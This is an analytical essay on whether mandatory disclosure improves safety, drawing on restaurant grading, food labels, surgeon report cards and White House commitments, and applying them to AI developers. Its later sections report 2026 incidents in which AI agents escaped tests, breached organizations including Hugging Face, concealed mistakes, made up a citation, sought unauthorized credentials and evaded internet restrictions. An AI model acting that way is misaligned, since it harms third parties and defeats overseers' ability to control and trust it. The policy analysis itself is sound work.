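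Restaurant grade cards are good evidence that a common format can create a market reward. Inspections already took place, but customers began to act on the results once they could see them at the door. Even in cities where display was voluntary, A-grade restaurants gained 3.3%. Jin and Leslie caution that this doesn't prove voluntary disclosure works nearly as well as compulsory disclosure, since those restaurants may have been preparing for a compulsory rule. They suggest that the gain was smaller in these cities because news reports hadn't explained that display was optional there, and restaurants that showed no card benefited from customers' misunderstanding.

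Reputation gave some restaurants a reason to keep clean even before the cards were introduced. An article in Choices, a magazine on agricultural economics, reports that restaurants in chains were cleaner on average than independent ones. Within chains, franchised restaurants tended to be dirtier than company-owned ones, apparently because a franchisee can benefit from the chain's good name without doing its share to maintain it. AI developers share a reputation in a similar way, as Anthropic acknowledged when it warned investors that another company's accident could hurt its business.

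Like a restaurant, a frontier developer sells to repeat customers and has a reputation to protect, but no inspector visits it unannounced and grades its model on a common scale. Diners also protect their own health when they choose a restaurant graded A over one graded C, whereas a company that buys a safer model may mainly be protecting strangers.

### Whether fewer people fell ill

Scores could have risen because kitchens were cleaner or because inspectors had become reluctant to give a B. Jin and Leslie checked hospital records and found that admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, which suggested that hygiene had improved. Advocates of disclosure laws cited this result for years.

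Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the result doesn't hold up. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found a very large salmonella outbreak in Southern California in the mid-1990s, so illness was already falling across the region when Los Angeles introduced the grade cards. In 1998, the rate of reported salmonella fell by 41% in neighboring Orange County, which didn't introduce grades, and by 20% in Los Angeles.

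Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test by applying the original method to the other Southern California counties, which had never introduced grades. They found an "effect" there about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

The outbreak exposed a flaw in the statistics. To separate the effect of grading from general trends, Jin and Leslie had compared foodborne illness with other digestive disorders, which restaurant hygiene shouldn't affect. Their model let the two kinds of illness follow different trends in Los Angeles but forced them to share one trend everywhere else. Foodborne admissions fell by about 17% both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, while admissions for other digestive disorders rose by 8% or 9% in both, so there was no difference between the areas for grading to explain. The single trend for the comparison area averaged its fall and rise into a fall of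 about 5%, which made the drop in Los Angeles look unusually steep.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness in Los Angeles had fallen relative to the rest of California. They acknowledged that the fall was pronounced only when compared with the center and north of the state, and insignificant when compared with the rest of the south. Both findings could be true if the Los Angeles rule had also made restaurants in nearby counties cleaner, but Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones. Two of them responded in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019).

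Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that customers responded to the grades still stands. But Jin and Leslie had relied on the hospital data to rule out lenient inspectors, and without that data it is uncertain how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. By the end of 1998, about 70% of restaurants were scoring above 90, which might mean that most had improved or that an A had become easier to get.

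Restaurant inspectors may not always grade accurately. The Transparency Policy Project (2015) reports that Daniel Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption* (2020), a study of the Los Angeles inspections, warns that small details in a disclosure rule's design can encourage regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the businesses they supervise. Scoring 90 instead of 89 is worth thousands of dollars to a restaurant, and the inspector loses nothing by raising the score.

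An AI disclosure rule could fail in the same way. Customers might well pay more for a model with a good official grade, but developers would then want the grade whether or not they had to make the model safer to get it.

### Fat content on salad dressing

Until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 took effect, American food companies could choose whether to put nutrition facts on most products. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) used supermarket data to study what happened to salad dressing sales when labels became compulsory.

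Unraveling was only partial before the law required labels. Every low-fat dressing already had one, but most of the fattier dressings did not. The unlabeled dressings varied widely in fat content, and shoppers couldn't tell a moderately fatty one from the fattiest. Once the law required labels, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly.

The model with costly proof predicts this. A compulsory label hurts the worst of the silent companies most, because buyers had been judging all the silent companies by the group's average. Shoppers also responded to the new information, even though any company could have provided it earlier at low cost.

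AI developers' disclosure is also partial, and their silence is hard to interpret. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 Chinese releases, which could include both harmless and dangerous models. A law requiring results for all of them would help customers tell the two apart only if a suitable measure existed. A laboratory can measure a dressing's fat content with a standard method and report it as one number, but no such number exists for how likely a model is to help with an attack, because that depends on the safeguards, the prompt and the user's persistence.

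A fatty salad dressing harms the person who eats it, but an AI catastrophe would also harm people who never used the model. In *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?*, the US Department of Agriculture economists Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff concluded that compulsory labels are usually better at filling gaps in what buyers know than at dealing with externalities such as environmental damage. If they are right, a label would do more to reduce an AI model's everyday mistakes than its catastrophic risks. They also observed that compulsory labels may at first change what manufacturers make more than what shoppers choose. Similarly, an AI developer might fix an embarrassing result before having to publish it, even if few customers would have read the report.

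### Report cards for heart surgeons

The publication of death rates for heart surgery offers a warning about compulsory disclosure. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass operations in December 1990 and added individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can learn things from examining a patient that the databases don't record.

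Early studies found that deaths after bypass surgery fell sharply in New York. That could be misleading if surgeons had started turning away patients who were likely to die. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 fairly healthy patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 very sick ones, of whom 10% die. The surgeon's published death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon refuses ten of the sick patients, it falls to 2%. But if 20% of the sick patients die without the operation, expected deaths among all 100 patients rise from 2.8 to 3.8.

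Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) checked for this in *Is More Information Better?* by comparing trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states among elderly Americans who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. Because heart attacks are emergencies, hospitals have little control over which patients arrive with one, but surgeons can choose whom to offer a bypass.

After the report cards, surgeons in the two states performed more bypass operations but shifted them from sicker patients to healthier ones. Spending rose and patients' health got worse overall, particularly among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. In a survey the study cites, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to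 find a surgeon for very ill patients.

The report cards did improve the match between patients and hospitals, which matters because hospital quality probably makes more difference to very sick patients. Detailed safety results could similarly help a drug company and a school choose different models.

AI developers have at least as many ways as surgeons to improve a score without making anyone safer. Developers mostly choose their own tests, whereas the state chose the measure for surgeons. If the public judged a developer by how rarely its model helps with dangerous biology, the developer could have the model refuse more requests from legitimate biologists, much as surgeons could turn away sick patients. It could also keep a risky model for internal use, where the public sees no report. If the public judged a developer by its number of incidents, it could look less hard for them.

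A regulator could reduce these problems by collecting data on the people a developer turns away as well as those it serves. For a model, this would mean publishing how often the safeguards block legitimate requests and how often they stop dangerous ones. The heart attack study revealed the harm only because its data included patients who never had an operation.

### Promises to the White House

Governments can also influence companies by asking for voluntary commitments while regulation remains a possibility. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight such commitments to the Biden White House, which said they would last until regulations covering the same issues took effect. The commitments included internal and external testing, security, public reporting and research on risks. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

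*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%, while Apple scored lowest at 13.3%.

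The companies' disclosures were roughly what one would expect from their commercial incentives. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but even OpenAI missed the indicator for reporting its models' limitations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models. Eleven companies offered no evidence that they had kept their promise to protect model weights from theft, and the average score for that commitment was 17%. One passage of the study gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores.

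Some of the low scores have innocent explanations. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a company might have excellent security and sensibly say little about it. Some companies had also signed commitments that hardly applied to them, such as protecting the weights of models they didn't develop. The average score for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92.2%, partly because companies that made neither got full marks. Among the eight companies that did make them, the average was 83.9%. The two people who scored the companies initially agreed on only 75.6% of decisions, largely because the White House had worded the commitments vaguely.

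The study also can't show what the commitments changed, because nobody had measured the same indicators beforehand. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies, but the leading developers might have done most of this without the commitments. Wang and colleagues suspect the same of the seven original signatories, who outscored the companies that joined in September 2023.

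Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises state exactly what a company must do and what evidence would prove that it has done so. For example, they suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing. This would give a promise some of the force of a law, because journalists and customers could see who had broken it. The White House Accord of September 2026 will be worth little more than the 2023 commitments if nobody can check whether the companies keep it.

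### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic went further than the White House asked when it promised, in the September 2023 first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. In *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

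Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense when competitors were moving so fast. Askell and colleagues described this race, and Anthropic's reasoning is plausible but limited. A pause by one of several similar companies might delay dangerous models only slightly and would cost that company a lot.

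A promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive. If Anthropic will pause only when it is well ahead, the promise no longer applies when competition puts the most pressure on safety. Transformer headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that he understood the decision but took it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He also worried that danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

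Anthropic's new policy requires regular risk reports and a published plan for improving safety. These disclosure commitments replace an earlier promise about how the company would act. Readers may learn more than before, but they have less assurance that Anthropic will halt any work because of bad results.

Disclosure law may also discourage promises of this kind. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the safest course is to remove any promise it might want to break. There seems to be no evidence that this influenced Anthropic, which gave competition as its reason. The timing fits the idea that legal duties make companies more cautious about what they promise, but one company's decision can't show that they do.

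### Why developers ask for rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked governments to regulate them, which companies don't often do. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and both companies backed further AI bills in California in 2026. On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported.

The generous explanation is that developers want to act responsibly but would lose customers to careless rivals if they did so alone. A common rule would let them test their models properly without that risk. In Laufer and colleagues' model, binding duties on both companies raise the profits of both. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pledge fits this account, since the company objected to restraint that didn't apply to its competitors.

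The less generous explanation is that rules cost smaller rivals a larger share of their revenue. A disclosure law that costs every company $5 million a year would take 1% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but less than 0.01% from one that earns $65 billion. Research on food labels offers some support. *The Effect of Standardized Information on Firm Survival and Marketing Strategies* found that large companies had an advantage in responding to labeling regulation. They used their size, resources and business relationships to get better distribution, according to the trade magazine Progressive Grocer (*Study: Nutrition Labels Can Hurt Food Industry Competition*). The researchers found little sign that these companies then raised prices, but urged governments to count the brands that might disappear as a cost of disclosure rules.

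This explanation fits the current AI laws poorly, because they exempt companies with revenue of $500 million or less from most duties. Training a frontier model also costs so much that the added cost of writing a safety framework would keep hardly anyone out of the market. The explanation would be more convincing if developers were asking for licenses, or for expensive audits of every model regardless of size.

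The companies' record suggests another motive. In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safeguards against catastrophic harm and let the state sue developers that failed to provide them. Anthropic gave the bill only guarded support, after lawmakers had softened it. By contrast, both companies were already publishing most of what SB 53 requires, so a rule like it costs them little and obliges less open competitors to catch up. A national rule could also replace several state ones, which would save the companies legal work and might remove stricter duties such as Illinois's audits.

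These motives can coexist, and a rule that suits OpenAI may still benefit the public. The best test of a developer's sincerity is whether it supports rules that would change its own behavior, such as a requirement for outside audits with published results or a deadline for reporting incidents it would rather keep quiet.

### Who revealed the incidents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of tests or attacked other organizations. State law required few of these disclosures, if any. Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI arguably had no duty to report even the attack on Hugging Face.

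| Made public in 2026 | What came out | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face reported a breach by an AI agent | The victim found it |
| July 21 | OpenAI said its agents were responsible | Outside discovery |
| July 30 | Anthropic said its models had breached three organizations since April | Apparently choice, after OpenAI's announcement |
| August 26 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack | Choice, under public pressure |
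| Early September | Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident | Apparently choice |
| Mid-September | OpenAI disclosed six further incidents | Choice |
| By September 25 | OpenAI said an agent had evaded internet restrictions, and that others had probed US government sites | Unclear |

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 is weak evidence of voluntary candor, because Hugging Face had already described the attack. OpenAI made the announcement a day after identifying its own agents as the likely source, but silence would have been risky. If admitting an incident costs a developer $100 million and getting caught hiding it costs $1 billion, the developer does better by admitting it whenever the chance of discovery is above 10%. With a victim investigating and many employees aware of the incident, the chance was probably much higher.

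Anthropic had more choice about whether to disclose. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the breaches occurred in badly configured evaluations dating back to April, and a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed this nine days after OpenAI's admission, which may have prompted it to search its own records or made it less damaging to be the second company with such news. The disclosure may be the reciprocity that Askell and colleagues hoped for, but Anthropic could equally have feared that others would find out.

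OpenAI's September report of six incidents is the best example of disclosure by choice. According to Scripps News, the incidents had occurred over the previous six months and included models concealing mistakes, making up a citation, looking for credentials they weren't authorized to have, and uploading files to the public internet. Outsiders would probably never have learned about most of these otherwise. OpenAI also published a procedure for tracking and reporting such incidents, which it called voluntary because the industry had no common standard.

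Even in this case, new regulation was possible. OpenAI had called for national rules about a week before the report, and a senator had just opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. In the same week as the report, California's governor ordered state agencies to draft stronger safety recommendations. Two members of Congress proposed up to 20 years in prison for developers who violated a ban on artificial superintelligence. A company facing possible regulation has good reason to show that it can report incidents without a law, and to shape the standard if one passes.

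The number six is also hard to interpret. OpenAI decided which events were "unexpected or concerning", and readers don't know how many it left out or how closely it watched its agents. A company that reported none might have safer models or poorer monitoring, just as a surgeon with a low death rate might be more skillful or more selective about patients.

### Whether candor attracted investigators

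Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. OpenAI's first statement left many questions unanswered, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what the agents had been told to do, and how long the company took to notice. Answering any of them could have led to more criticism. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies combine their reports and leave out names, so that officials learn about problems without punishing whoever found them.

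The inquiries of 2026 support this warning less than they might seem to. Senator Josh Hawley opened his inquiry into OpenAI in September because of the Hugging Face attack, which would have become known whatever OpenAI said. The FTC's investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers became public around the end of that month. According to Axios, it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so that disclosure can't have caused it. A proper test would compare companies that disclosed incidents with companies that kept similar ones secret, but outsiders can't tell which companies did the latter.

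### What revenue growth can't show

Reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue above $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion at the end of September, though the second figure is uncertain because it came from unnamed sources cited by Axios. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, five months after the company dropped its pledge to pause, and its quarterly revenue kept rising. One might conclude from this growth that customers don't mind bad news about safety, or that disclosure costs a developer nothing.

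Neither conclusion follows, because nobody knows how much the companies would have earned without the bad publicity. If OpenAI's annualized revenue reached $70 billion but would otherwise have reached $75 billion, the incidents cost it $5 billion a year in sales even though its revenue rose sharply. New models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also came out in the same period, and demand for AI was already growing quickly.

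Customers also had limited ability to react. A company with an annual contract can't leave in September because of something it read in July. The two leading developers had disclosed similar incidents within nine days of each other, so even customers who care a great deal about safety may have seen no reason to switch. Some may have taken the attacks as proof of how capable the models were.

Much of the cost wouldn't appear in revenue. Lawyers had to answer the inquiries, and engineers had to investigate the incidents. OpenAI paused some of its training, shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra and postponed its share offering. But most of these costs came from the incidents or from the company's decision to be more careful, so OpenAI might have faced them even if it had told the public nothing.

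Researchers could get a better answer from sales records. Banks and hospitals presumably worry more than advertising agencies about an agent that breaks into other systems. If their renewal rate fell by 6 percentage points after a disclosure while the rate among less sensitive customers fell by 2, the 4-point difference would be a rough estimate of how much the news reduced renewals. To separate the effect of the incident from the effect of admitting it, researchers would also need cases in which an outsider broke the story first. Only the developers have the renewal figures, and they have no obligation to publish them.
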